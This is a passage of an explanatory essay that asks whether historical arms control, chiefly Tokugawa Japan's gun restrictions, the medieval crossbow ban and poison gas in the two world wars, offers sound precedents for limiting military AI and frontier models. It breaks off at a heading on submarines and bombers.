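# Historical arms control as a guide to limiting military AI and other dual-use technologies

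## What a historical precedent has to show

Arms control is any agreed, imposed or tacit limit on developing, making, holding, spreading or using a weapon. Rulers and governments have tried it on crossbows, poison gas, battleships and nuclear missiles, with very uneven results. Supporters and opponents of limits on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite such cases as precedents, or evidence of what can happen with AI. Some campaigners want states to ban weapons that pick their own targets. Others want a pause, a temporary halt to training or releasing AI models above some stated level.

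In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas lists many technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. The examples include firearms, banned for 250 years under the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers from 1603 to 1868. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) offers a similar list, from nuclear energy to human cloning, and concludes that restraint (not building, holding or using a technology when one could) is common. Neither Maas nor Grace makes the simplest hopeful argument, that the world can give up AI because Japan gave up the gun. Maas warns that the history provides no blueprint and that AI lacks many of the features that made past bans possible.

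The rival argument is that no country ever gave up a useful weapon, so none will give up AI. In 2013 Bloomberg's editors wrote that bans on specific weapons "have almost never been effective", a line that Duck of Minerva's *Resistance is Not Futile* (2013) quotes and disputes. The National Interest's *AI Weapons Are Here to Stay* holds that states will use a weapon if it works on the battlefield. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of military law writing for the Hoover Institution, argues more carefully that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. Because her claim allows exceptions, it is much weaker than the claim that no country ever gave up a useful weapon, and it needs a different sort of evidence.

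### The form of the argument

Both slogans are arguments by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the standard form, in which two things are alike in certain known respects, one has a further feature, and the other is inferred to have it too. This form alone allows far too many inferences. In the encyclopedia's example, sameness of colour among swans has the same logical properties as congruence among line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but it doesn't follow that congruent line segments do. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse therefore required a causal link between the features two cases share and the feature being inferred. She also ruled out analogies in which the new case is known to lack something essential to that link.

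For arms control, Hesse's demand turns the slogan into an argument with three premises:

1. A limit on some technology held in the past.
2. It held because of certain causes.
3. AI shares those causes.

If all three premises are true, there is reason to think a limit on AI could hold. The pessimist's argument has the same structure, with "failed" in place of "held". Any one premise can be false even if the other two are true.

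A case from Maas's list shows how a historical precedent can mislead. For centuries nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills, because people mistakenly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The restraint was real, but the law never existed, so the case is evidence about rumour and legal uncertainty, not about whether bans work. The story of Japan and the gun needs the same check before anyone uses it as a precedent.

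An account of a precedent can also get the events right but their cause wrong. In the Second World War, Germany murdered people with gas on a vast scale but never used it against an enemy that could retaliate with gas. One possible explanation is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas in war. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, instead credit reciprocity, meaning that each side keeps to a limit because the other does and would retaliate against a violation. If the Protocol restrained Germany, AI needs a treaty. But if fear of retaliation did, a treaty on AI will achieve little where violators have no retaliation to fear.

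In other cases, the history and the explanation are both sound, but AI differs in ways that matter. States agreed in 1995 to ban lasers that blind permanently, and the ban has held well. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this partly to how little armies gave up, since they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. That reason would not apply to a limit on AI that deprived armies of something they could get in no other way. Maas lists other conditions that seem to have helped countries hold back on their own: long development with uncertain benefits and nothing profitable to sell along the way, a single institution in charge of the technology, and public aversion. He judges all of these absent or weaker for AI. AI companies clearly do have something to sell along the way, since each new model has paying customers.

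Pessimists have to meet the same standard. Early twentieth-century limits on submarines and aerial bombing failed, but Scharre and Lamberth attribute the failure to rules that allowed some uses and forbade others, a distinction that was very hard to maintain in wartime. They think outright bans might have worked better. If so, the failure of those limits is weak evidence against banning a particular AI weapon outright.

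In *Thinking in Time*, reviewed in the Small Wars Journal, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May advised policymakers to list likenesses and differences before trusting a historical comparison. That is a sensible start, but counting the items on each list doesn't show whether the comparison holds. How much a difference matters depends on why the earlier limit worked. For example, the fact that uranium is a metal and AI is software matters a great deal if a nuclear limit held because inspectors could weigh the metal, but hardly at all if it held because governments feared the same war.

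### Possibility and likelihood

A precedent in arms control can show that a limit is possible or indicate how likely a limit is to hold, and people often confuse these two conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a corresponding distinction between analogies that show an idea is worth taking seriously and analogies that raise its probability by some degree.

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that no country ever gave up a useful weapon, and poison gas is a fair candidate. As Scharre and Lamberth point out, the mere threat of gas forces enemy troops to wear masks that narrow their vision, hamper their breathing and spoil their aim. Most states have nonetheless refrained from using it. Military value, meaning how much a weapon helps its owner win compared with the alternatives, has to be estimated separately from what armies went on to do. If a sceptic instead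 argues that gas cannot have been very useful, or states would have kept using it, the claim becomes true by definition. It then can't be used to predict anything about AI, because nobody could know which AI systems were useful until armies had kept or dropped them. Even with a separate estimate, the gas case shows only that states can forgo a weapon of moderate value, not whether a given AI system belongs in that class.

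Showing that an outcome is likely is harder, because it takes many cases, fairly chosen. Geddes (1990), *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, illustrates why with research on economic growth. Scholars had studied a handful of fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), found that all of them kept their trade unions weak, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries on labour repression from 1 to 4 and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across a broad set of countries that included slow growers, where governments repressed labour just as often, the figure was 7 per cent, and more repression went with very slightly lower growth.

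Collections of successful restraint can lead to the same mistake. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* gathers cases in which someone gave up substantial value from a technology because of the harm to others. These cases show that restraint happens and help in looking for what might cause it, but they can't give a success rate because the collection leaves out the temptations that people gave in to. Maas's longer survey lists about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need investigation. He suspects a bias in the opposite direction, because people remember the dangerous weapons that arms control failed to stop and mostly forget the weapons that nobody built. He is probably right about what people remember, but we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many successes were forgotten and how many failures were left out.

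Whether a precedent shows successful restraint also depends on whether one counts countries or technologies. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, puts the number that have ever acquired them at ten, and Maas reports that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. Restraint is therefore the normal outcome for a country, but it failed for the technology as a whole, because the bomb exists and several states hold large arsenals. The count by country bears on whether most countries will stay out of a race to build the most powerful AI, and the count by technology bears on whether everyone will. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear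 age, notes that scholars have only one case of the technology's history and cannot see how events would have gone otherwise.

### What a limit covers and what form it takes

"Arms control worked" can mean that a weapon never existed, or that armies kept it in storage. Scharre and Lamberth sort limits by the stage of a weapon's life they apply to, and the table adapts their scheme.

| Stage | What the limit stops | Example |
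|---|---|---|
| Spread | Access for those who lack the technology (nonproliferation) | The 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Development | Design and testing | The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, which stayed on the drawing board |
| Production | Manufacture | The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines |
| Possession | Holding the weapon, or more than an agreed number | The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which capped fleets of large warships |
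| Use | Employing the weapon in war | The 1925 Geneva Protocol on gas |

The history of chemical weapons shows how far apart these stages can be. The Geneva Protocol was a use ban, a rule against using a weapon in war, and as Trabucco notes, it did not restrict stockpiles. Countries could therefore keep chemical weapons without violating the protocol. Almost seventy years passed before states agreed on a comprehensive possession ban, a rule against having the weapon at all, in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

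The form of a limit varies too. A ruler may impose one on his own subjects, as the Tokugawa shoguns did in the usual telling. States may sign a binding treaty or agree informally, as in the Australia Group, whose members have coordinated their export rules since 1985 to keep the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons from spreading. A limit can also be tacit. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of the United States and the Soviet Union holding back from anti-satellite weapons. Both countries tested such weapons during the Cold War but did not build large arsenals of them.

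### Which AI the precedent is about

AI is a dual-use technology. Scharre and Lamberth use the term for technologies with both civilian and military applications, while Hatz uses it for those with the potential to do great good and great harm. Under either definition, a limit aimed at the dangerous use tends to restrict the valuable one too, so more people have reason to resist it than would resist a ban on a weapon such as nerve gas.

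The United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, although banks and businesses wanted it as well as armies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites those rules as a precedent for legal control of AI research and says that they held back private work on cryptography until 1996. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) also discusses the rules but questions whether such controls last, because experts carry their knowledge to whichever country rewards them best. Both readings fit a limit that worked for a time and then failed, so a precedent has to show how long the limit held.

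These debates involve three kinds of AI, and a precedent that suits one may mislead about the others. One kind is the autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Such weapons are already in use in some conflicts, according to *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* in Issues in Science and Technology. Of the three kinds, they are the most like past weapons, because a state can name the weapon and renounce it.

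A decision-support system is military software that proposes targets or actions to a human who decides. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of War* (Boyd, 2025) describes Ukrainian and Russian forces using AI to help find targets and support tactical decisions. The United Nations has begun to treat such uses separately from autonomous weapons. In a December 2024 resolution, the General Assembly asked governments about military AI in areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, and Japan (2025) responded with a working paper. The ban on blinding lasers is a poor guide to limiting decision-support systems, because targeting software can run on ordinary computers and a person still gives the order, so there is no distinctive object or act to forbid.

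Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build them, mostly for civilian customers, and training one takes an enormous amount of compute (computing work, counted in arithmetic operations). Past limits on research and scarce materials look more relevant to these models than bans on particular weapons. The right comparison may vary even among general-purpose models. Vermeer suggests nuclear governance as a precedent for AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor, and genetic engineering as a precedent for AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain.

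### Five questions for any precedent

1. *What exactly is limited?* The answer should name a technology and a stage. Scharre and Lamberth observe that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas", and compare it to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century.

2. *Did the past case happen as told?* This covers how long the limit lasted, whom it bound, and how much of the technology remained in use under it.

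3. *Why did the limit hold or fail?* An explanation drawn from successes needs testing against failures. If the supposed cause was just as common where limits collapsed, it explains little.

4. *Could others see a breach?* Verification is the means by which parties find out whether others are keeping to a limit. Rival navies could watch a battleship under construction, whereas the capabilities of an AI system, as Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, point out, are difficult to measure.

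5. *Does the AI case share the causes?* The answer can change with time. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments may lose the option of restraining AI as chips spread to smaller countries and companies publish more efficient ways to train models on scattered hardware. A precedent that depends on a few countries controlling the equipment could fit AI now and no longer fit it some years on.

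## Did Japan give up the gun?

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is the most famous example of a country abandoning an effective weapon. Most English-language accounts of it rest on one short book, *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. According to an essay in the Nippon Foundation's online library, Perrin learned while serving in the Korean War that a Japanese army with guns had reached the Chinese border several centuries before the Americans. He later offered Japan as a model for controlling nuclear weapons. His thesis, quoted in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)*, was that a civilised country "voluntarily chose to give up an advanced military weapon" and succeeded.

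### The story as Perrin told it

In 1543 a storm drove a ship carrying Portuguese traders to Tanegashima, a small island south of Kyushu. The traders had matchlock muskets, which fire when a smouldering cord touches the powder. According to the traditional account, which Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) repeats in *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, the island's lord bought two and ordered a local sword maker to copy them. Regional lords were fighting one another across the country and quickly adopted the new weapon. Watt (1979) reports in *A Giant Step Back*, a review of Perrin's book, that a single army brought 10,000 gunners to a battle in 1575, and that some twenty years later the Japanese could land 40,000 in Korea. Perrin believed that Japan had probably overtaken every European nation in the number and quality of its guns and in skill with them, and lagged only in artillery.

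Tokugawa Ieyasu consolidated his hold on Japan in 1603. By Scharre and Lamberth's account, his government ordered all gunsmiths to move to the town of Nagahama in 1607 and required its approval for every gun they made. It approved almost no orders except its own. From 1609 it paid the gunsmiths a salary whether or not they made guns, and it paid extremely high prices for the few guns it bought. Some gunsmiths took up sword making anyway.

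Gun production was tiny. In 1673, according to *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, the government had a standing order for 53 large matchlocks and 334 small ones in alternating years. For most of the eighteenth century the numbers were 35 and 250. At that rate, a hundred years would have produced about 14,000 guns, in a country with half a million samurai, the hereditary warrior class.

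In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy sailed into Tokyo Bay to force Japan to open its ports. The cannons guarding the coast were more than 200 years old and fired shot of six to eight pounds, while Perry had 64-pounders.

Perrin gave several causes, and Watt took the hostility of the samurai to be the main one. They had spent their careers mastering the sword, spear and bow, and a peasant with a matchlock and a little training could now kill them. They also made up 7 to 10 per cent of the population, enough for their opinion to matter, while the warrior class in European countries made up less than 1 per cent. The Nippon Foundation essay lists three reasons from Perrin's book: a wish to restore a code of ethics that guns had undermined, Japan's reputation abroad as impossible to invade, and contempt for a Western culture of guns, Christianity and commerce. The essay finds some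 truth in each but doubts that ethics or taste could decide a matter on which a nation's survival depends.

Scharre and Lamberth brought the story into the debate on AI. They call it "one of the most successful weapons restrictions ever" and contrast it with the medieval popes' bans on the crossbow, which failed completely. Their version is more careful than Perrin's. Maas lists a ban, but they point out that Japan never officially outlawed guns. They treat the country's political situation as decisive and say samurai culture only made guns less appealing. They also conclude that outright bans on firearms could not last. But they still describe 250 years of "relinquishment", which historians of Japan dispute.

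### Guns in the villages

*Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018), by an arms trade researcher at Meiji University, compares Perrin's account with the work of Japanese historians, chiefly Hisashi Fujiki, Kouichi Takei and Manabu Tsukamoto. Perrin claimed that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637 and became almost entirely gun-free. The historians reject this outright, but few people outside Japan noticed because they published in Japanese, and even Japanese specialists in international relations went on citing Perrin. In the American debate over gun control, campaigners for tighter laws present the story as a success, while David Kopel, a member of the National Rifle Association, argues that giving up guns required a dictatorship.

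Retellings often begin with the "sword hunt" of 1588, ordered by Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who unified Japan before the Tokugawa. The first article of his ordinance told peasants to surrender swords, short swords, bows, spears and firearms. The second mentioned only swords and short swords, and in practice officials concentrated on those. Enomoto reports that the government made no concerted effort to take peasants' guns, and that some orders expressly let them keep guns to use against boar, deer and other pests. In three areas near Hideyoshi's castle, the rules seem to have banned firing guns but not owning them. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) cites a list of what officials collected in Kaga province: 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 160 spears and no guns. The main purpose of the hunt was to make rank visible, because carrying both a long and a short sword would now mark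 a man as a warrior.

Under the Tokugawa, the lords of regional domains counted the guns in their villages. Hosokawa Tadatoshi found that peasants in the main parts of his Kumamoto domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. He wanted peasants armed, and in 1633 he had ordered them to carry short swords and penalised those who did not. On Shiiba mountain, in the south, 955 households owned 436 hunting guns in 1745, and by 1836 the number of guns had risen to 586. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and warriors had 200.

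These are places where records happen to survive, and several are in hunting country, so they can't give a national average. *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell, 2009) cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation. It adds that the true number could have been far higher, because the estimate is based on the size of the samurai population and may miss guns in the villages.

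The authorities did take guns away, however, and on a larger scale than Enomoto's summary suggests. From the mid-seventeenth century they sorted village guns by purpose, allowed some and confiscated the rest, first around Edo (now Tokyo) and then, under the shogun Tsunayoshi, across the country. Galindo García gives survey results from several domains, three of which had very large confiscations.

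| Domain | Village guns in permitted categories | Guns confiscated |
|---|---|---|
| Matsumoto | 540 | 500 |
| Owari | 2,780 | 3,080 |
| Kishū | 6,994 | 8,013 |

The Matsumoto figures add up to 1,040, so the "more than 1,000" guns of 1687 probably include 500 that officials then removed. The peasants would still have kept more than twice as many guns as the warriors had. The table shows that the government reduced the number of unlicensed guns, sometimes by half, but deliberately left thousands in use.

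Japan's rulers showed little desire to disarm the countryside, even after a rebellion. In 1637 an estimated 14,000 peasants rose against their lords in Shimabara and Amakusa, in western Japan. Three decades after the order sending gunsmiths to Nagahama, both sides still used guns heavily at the siege that ended the revolt (Keith 2008). The government's army of about 120,000 struggled, perhaps partly because the rebels had become good shots by shooting at animals every day. Afterwards the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his territory. The central government removed him for failing to prevent the uprising, and in 1639 his replacement returned the guns.

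Howell explains that peasants wanted guns to scare or kill the animals that ate their crops, and that through most of the period people regarded a village gun as a farm implement. Villages near Edo spent considerable money on their guns. In 1729, for example, a gunsmith billed the headman of one village, Sanbagawa, for repairing 35 guns, seven of which needed new barrels.

Enomoto traces Japan's strict modern gun law to the Allied occupation after 1945, not to this period. American commanders demanded that civilians hand over their weapons, and by the end of March 1946 the authorities had collected 384,212 hunting rifles, along with huge quantities of military arms.

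### Licences and restraint in use

Peasants who had guns seldom shot anyone, partly because of a licensing system that villages largely ran themselves. In law, a farmer's gun belonged to the lord. The domain kept a register, and the farmer held a licence on a wooden tag that allowed him to use the gun for a stated purpose. The village decided who was fit to have a gun. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep his for another year, but the village judged him selfish and gave it to someone it trusted more. Villagers sealed guns that nobody was using, and they had to report repairs and replacements to keep the register accurate.

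Harsh laws backed the licences. An ordinance of 1610 forbade peasants to use bows, spears or guns in quarrels over land and water, on penalty of death for everyone in the village. Villages that owned hundreds of weapons are recorded as having avoided fights with their neighbours because they feared the government. They also had less need to fight, since courts and lords now settled disputes that villages had once settled by force.

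The historians whom Enomoto follows infer that peasants and their own lords had an informal agreement not to use guns on each other. Peasants protested often, usually to bargain over taxes and very rarely to overthrow anyone. They brought guns to these protests and fired them as signals, but did not aim at people. The lords did not shoot at the protesters either. By the mid-eighteenth century the central government generally forbade them to, unless the peasants had used guns first, but these historians think the lords held back mainly because a lord who shot his own peasants would lose his standing as their legitimate ruler. Nobody wrote such an agreement down, so it remains an interpretation of how people behaved, but it fits the rarity of exceptions like the rising of 1637.

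The arrangement weakened in the nineteenth century, as more people lost their land and some joined armed gangs. Inspectors in the late 1830s found unregistered "hidden guns" in 498 villages in the region around Edo. Howell argues that from the 1840s villagers came to think of their guns as weapons. In the 1860s the authorities called on licensed gun owners to fight.

### Policy or peace?

The village counts show that Japan still had guns, but they are consistent with a narrower claim, that the shogunate deliberately stopped guns from being made in quantity and improved. Alexander Astroth defended that part of Perrin's thesis in a 2013 article, *The decline of Japanese firearm manufacturing and proliferation in the seventeenth century*. In passages quoted in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, he writes that manufacture and innovation ceased because the government "deliberately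 put an end to" them, not because peace had made guns irrelevant. He adds that once the lords could no longer get guns at home or from abroad, the government had no need to produce them for itself. The same essay quotes two historians who hold the opposite view. Peter Lorge thinks that peace made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant, and Conrad Totman thinks that guns "went out of style because war ended".

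The dates support Astroth on manufacture. Ieyasu's government issued the Nagahama order in 1607, eight years before he defeated his last domestic enemies at Osaka. The order was aimed at rivals who might still fight, so peace cannot have caused it. Gun production did not collapse then, though. In Sakai, the other great gunmaking centre, Galindo García reports that output rose from 290 guns a year in the 1620s to about 2,500 in the 1660s. The famous figures of a few hundred guns every two years are for Nagahama alone and leave out most of Japan's mid-century output. The steepest falls in production followed new restrictions on village guns, imposed around Edo in 1657 and extended nationwide some decades later. The country had long been at peace by then, so the restrictions explain the falls better than peace does. Demand had not disappeared, since villagers who could not get a licensed gun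 bought one illegally.

Gunmaking did not cease entirely. Gunsmiths at Sakai and elsewhere kept working, and some lords evaded the controls. According to MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn the trade, then set up a hidden gun works that ran until the nineteenth century.

Peace better explains why the guns didn't improve. The flintlock, which strikes its own spark instead of using a burning cord, had reached Japan by 1643, but the shoguns chose not to adopt it. They had no war to fight, and farmers who used guns to scare off boar had little need for better ones. Samurai kept practising with matchlocks, but as a martial art. Eight schools of gunnery, which prized individual marksmanship, produced 72 scrolls of instruction between 1608 and 1621.

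In 1865 the lord of Satsuma watched a contest that showed how far Japanese guns had fallen behind. In a description quoted by Toru Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, masters of the matchlock fired repeatedly from two hundred yards at a metal target about three feet square. They mostly missed, and their few hits left only faint white marks. An 11-year-old boy then fired an American breech-loading rifle, and his bullets went halfway through the metal.

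Perrin's account is partly right. The shogunate controlled gun production, military development stalled, and people very rarely used guns against one another. But Japan did not disarm, and nobody gave up the gun voluntarily.

### Why the controls lasted

The four proposed explanations are the status of the warrior class, a single ruler, peace at home, and the absence of a strong foreign rival. Japan's history allows a rough test of them because only some of these conditions changed.

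Warrior status looks like the weakest explanation. Samurai already prized their swords in the sixteenth century, when their lords were equipping tens of thousands of gunners. Contempt for guns also seems unlikely to have driven policy after 1603, since many samurai studied gunnery and, from 1620, the shoguns opened each year with a ceremonial salvo. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* makes a reasonable case that status made the controls easier to impose but was not the reason for them. The largest samurai rebellion after the shogunate fell came within a year of a ban on carrying swords in public, and the Tokugawa might have met more resistance if samurai had felt the same way about guns.

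Japan gained a single ruler and internal peace at the same time, and the combination made a great difference. Morillo argues in *Guns and Government* (1995) that Japan before unification was in practice a group of independent states in "life-and-death competition". Under those conditions, the lords went from two imported muskets to armies of gunners in about thirty years. After one family had won, it could hold the others down. Lords had to spend long periods in Edo and leave their wives and heirs there, in effect as hostages. Guards at 53 checkpoints on the main roads searched for guns going into the city and hostages coming out. The evidence cannot separate the effect of a single ruler from the effect of peace, because the ruler enforced the peace.

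The absence of a foreign rival mattered just as much, as England shows. In 1523 Henry VIII forbade anyone with an income below £100 a year to own a gun, which restricted guns to the upper class. When England went to war with France in 1543, he allowed every male aged 16 or over to have one. Scharre and Lamberth use this contrast to argue that England faced external threats that Japan did not. The two policies were less alike than they assume, since Henry tried to keep guns from ordinary people altogether, while the Tokugawa licensed farmers to use them. Still, England also had a single ruler, and he lifted his limit after only twenty years, when a foreign war made armed subjects useful.

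Events in Japan after 1853 provide the same evidence. The government and the warrior class were the same as before, but a foreign fleet was now off the coast, and that threat was enough to end the policy of restricting guns almost at once. By 1855, according to Hoya, the shogunate was planning to manufacture 10,000 guns, and its contractors had made 8,000 by 1861. It also urged the lords to make their own guns, after two centuries of trying to stop them.

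### What the case implies for AI

The Tokugawa shogunate restricted gun production, above all for its potential enemies, and regulated who could use a gun and for what. It never tried to rid the country of guns, so Japan offers no precedent for a world that renounces powerful AI models. The closest equivalent in AI would be a government that licenses the companies that build such models and the people who use them.

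The shogunate was also unusually well equipped to detect violations. It put a magistrate in Nagahama to supervise the gunsmiths, and it could use the road checkpoints and village registers. Even so, Sendai's gun works ran in secret for generations. Copying a finished AI model doesn't require the forges, iron and trained smiths that a gun works needs, so a regulator with the shogunate's methods would miss more violations.

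The biggest difference is that the causes at work in Tokugawa Japan, a single ruler and a lasting peace, are absent among the countries developing AI, which are active rivals. Watt doubted as early as 1979 that a closed feudal society in a long peace could show that technology can be controlled, and later research strengthens that doubt. Japanese lords did not agree to stop arming; one of them defeated the others and then policed them. The case therefore doesn't support the idea that competitors will voluntarily abandon a useful technology. AI today is much more like the sixteenth century, when the lords were competing and guns spread everywhere, than like the Tokugawa peace.

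Japan could still serve as a precedent if it is treated as a miniature world. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* suggests this comparison for nuclear weapons, with the warring houses standing for the warring powers and the closed borders ensuring that nothing came in from outside. The comparison is fair, but it makes Japan a precedent for a world government, or for a single power strong enough to dictate to the rest. A treaty between the United States and China would create neither.

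The precedent fits better inside one country. A national government has authority over the AI companies on its territory, and it could do some of what the shogunate did, such as keeping production in a few supervised places or paying firms not to build. Henry VIII's experience suggests that such rules become harder to maintain as soon as a foreign rival seems threatening. A country that paused AI development on its own would also probably suffer the effects of falling behind sooner than Japan did. Japan kept its old matchlocks for more than two centuries before a better-armed fleet arrived, whereas competing AI developers release stronger models every few months.

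Perrin missed the most useful part of the Japanese case, which is that for some two centuries many people owned a dangerous tool, the gun, and hardly ever used it against each other. Enomoto thinks modern gun policymakers could learn from the licences, registers, background checks, safe storage and trust between villagers and officials. Much of that could also apply to AI systems that are too useful to ban. The informal understanding between lords and peasants also gives reason to hope that armies will hold military AI and refrain from some uses of it. But the lord and his peasants had to go on living together, and both answered to a government that could punish them. Rival states also deal with each other year after year, but they answer to no such government.

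## Why some weapons limits held and others failed

A limit between rival states lasts only while each would rather keep it than see everyone drop it. Scharre and Lamberth argue that whether this happens depends on how much states want the limit (desirability) and whether it can work in practice (feasibility).

A government decides how much it wants a limit by weighing the weapon's military value against its "horribleness". That word covers needless suffering, danger to civilians, and any threat to international stability or to the existing social order. Since a limit binds both sides, the government is also setting its wish to own the weapon against its wish that enemies should not. Feasibility depends mainly on four conditions:

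- a clear line between what is allowed and what is forbidden
- armed forces that can stay on the right side of that line in war
- some way for each side to see whether the others comply
- a small number of states whose agreement is essential

Reciprocity explains both why some limits held and why others failed. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre find that it matters far more than whether a limit is legally binding. They cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which one side's violation of the laws of war almost always led the other to violate them too, although democracies were somewhat slower to abandon a treaty.

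Two legal scholars had already made their own lists. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, names six traits of a weapon that affect how willing states are to accept rules on it. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, names eight features of successful bans. The table compares the three lists.

| What matters | Scharre and Lamberth | Watts | Crootof |
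|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Military value | Effectiveness | Ineffectiveness; other means to the same end |
| Harm | Horribleness | Wounds that army medicine can or cannot treat | Needless suffering; indiscriminate effects |
| Threat to the existing order | Part of horribleness | Disruptiveness | – |
| Stage of adoption | – | Novelty; deployment | – |
| The rule itself | Clear line; ability to comply; visible breaches | – | Clear and narrow wording |
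| Earlier rules | Success builds on success | – | Prior regulation |
| Politics | Number of states needed | Notoriety | Public concern; commitment of the states that matter |

All three rank military value first or near the top. They differ partly because they try to predict different things. Watts looks only at the weapon and asks whether states will tolerate any kind of rule on it. Crootof covers only bans, and half of her factors concern the treaty and its supporters.

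Crootof and Watts also disagree about how a weapon's cruelty affects the chances of a ban. Crootof thinks that calling a weapon needlessly cruel does little unless the injuries provoke public outrage, since campaigners have said it of nearly every weapon they opposed. Watts makes a narrower claim that is easier to check, which is that states readily ban weapons whose wounds army surgeons cannot treat, such as those that leave fragments invisible to X-rays, but resist limits on ordinary bullets and shrapnel, whose wounds field hospitals know how to treat.

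Scharre and Lamberth treat a weapon's disruptiveness as a reason to want a limit, while Watts treats it as a sign that the limit will fail. Both can be right, because a weapon that threatens the powerful gives them a motive to ban it and everyone else a motive to acquire it.

These lists explain past cases better than they predict new ones. The factors come from the same few dozen cases they are used to explain. Watts concedes that politics, timing and personalities can outweigh his six traits, and Crootof does not say how much weight to give each of her factors. Her last factor, state commitment, also nearly restates the result it is supposed to explain. Comparing cases that share some conditions and differ in others is more informative.

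### The crossbow

The medieval ban on the crossbow is the standard example of a futile limit. By the usual account, Pope Urban II banned its use against Christians in 1097, and Innocent II did so again in 1139. The decrees gave no reasons. Scharre and Lamberth reject the theory that the popes banned the crossbow because killing from a distance seemed inhuman, arguing that ordinary bows had a longer range and aroused no objection. Their argument is shaky, because the 1139 decree, as they quote it, condemns archers as well as crossbowmen.

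Their own explanation is more convincing. A crossbow allowed a peasant with a little training to kill a knight, and Watts reports that by the eleventh century its bolts could reliably pierce the best armour. Rulers therefore had reason to hate the weapon, but its military value outweighed this. It was widely used by the end of the twelfth century, and castle owners later required their tenants to keep one. English law forbade crossbows for centuries, but only so that ordinary men would keep up their skill with the longbow.

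The 1139 decree, the most famous failure in the history of arms control, may not have been meant to limit weapons. Watts cites a commentary that takes it to be about betting on archery at tournaments, which the synod of 1097 had already dealt with. He does not claim to know which reading is right.

### Poison gas in two world wars

In 1899, at a peace conference in The Hague, states agreed not to use projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The cloud killed or injured 6,000 French troops. When Britain and France protested, Germany answered that the agreement covered only projectiles.

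Germany was right about the wording, but the loophole did not cause the attack. German guns had already fired gas-filled shells at Neuve-Chapelle in October 1914 and at Bolimów, on the Russian front, in January 1915. Neither bombardment had any effect, and at Bolimów the cold turned the gas to liquid. By the spring of 1915 every army wanted something to break the deadlock, and nobody yet knew how little gas would achieve. Germany also feared that France would use poison gas first. French troops had thrown tear gas grenades in August 1914, and American newspapers had wrongly reported that France had a poison gas shell.

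Britain released its own chlorine a few months later at Loos, where the wind blew it back over British troops. By the end of the war, the armies had fired 66 million gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead.

During the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, yet they hardly used chemical weapons in battle. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use, but a treaty already banned gas shells when the First World War began, so the existence of a treaty cannot explain the difference between the two wars.

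Scharre and Lamberth think the main change was that governments had learned from experience that gas would add to the horror of war without deciding it. British plans against a German landing relied on explosives at the beaches and kept gas for captured ports, where dockworkers would have no protection. Retaliation was also certain. Many states had ratified the 1925 protocol on condition that it would lapse if an enemy used gas first. Japan did use small amounts against China, which had no gas to retaliate with.

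The simplicity of the rule helped as well. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom, whereas enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking to each other. Governments could also easily enforce the rule on their own side by keeping gas in central stores, so that no junior officer could start using it by mistake.

It is hard to say how much each of these causes contributed, because no government had to choose between keeping its gas in storage and winning the war with it. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded, and the United States considered using it in an invasion of Japan, which suggests that the restraint might not have lasted if a government had become desperate enough.

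### Submarines and bombers

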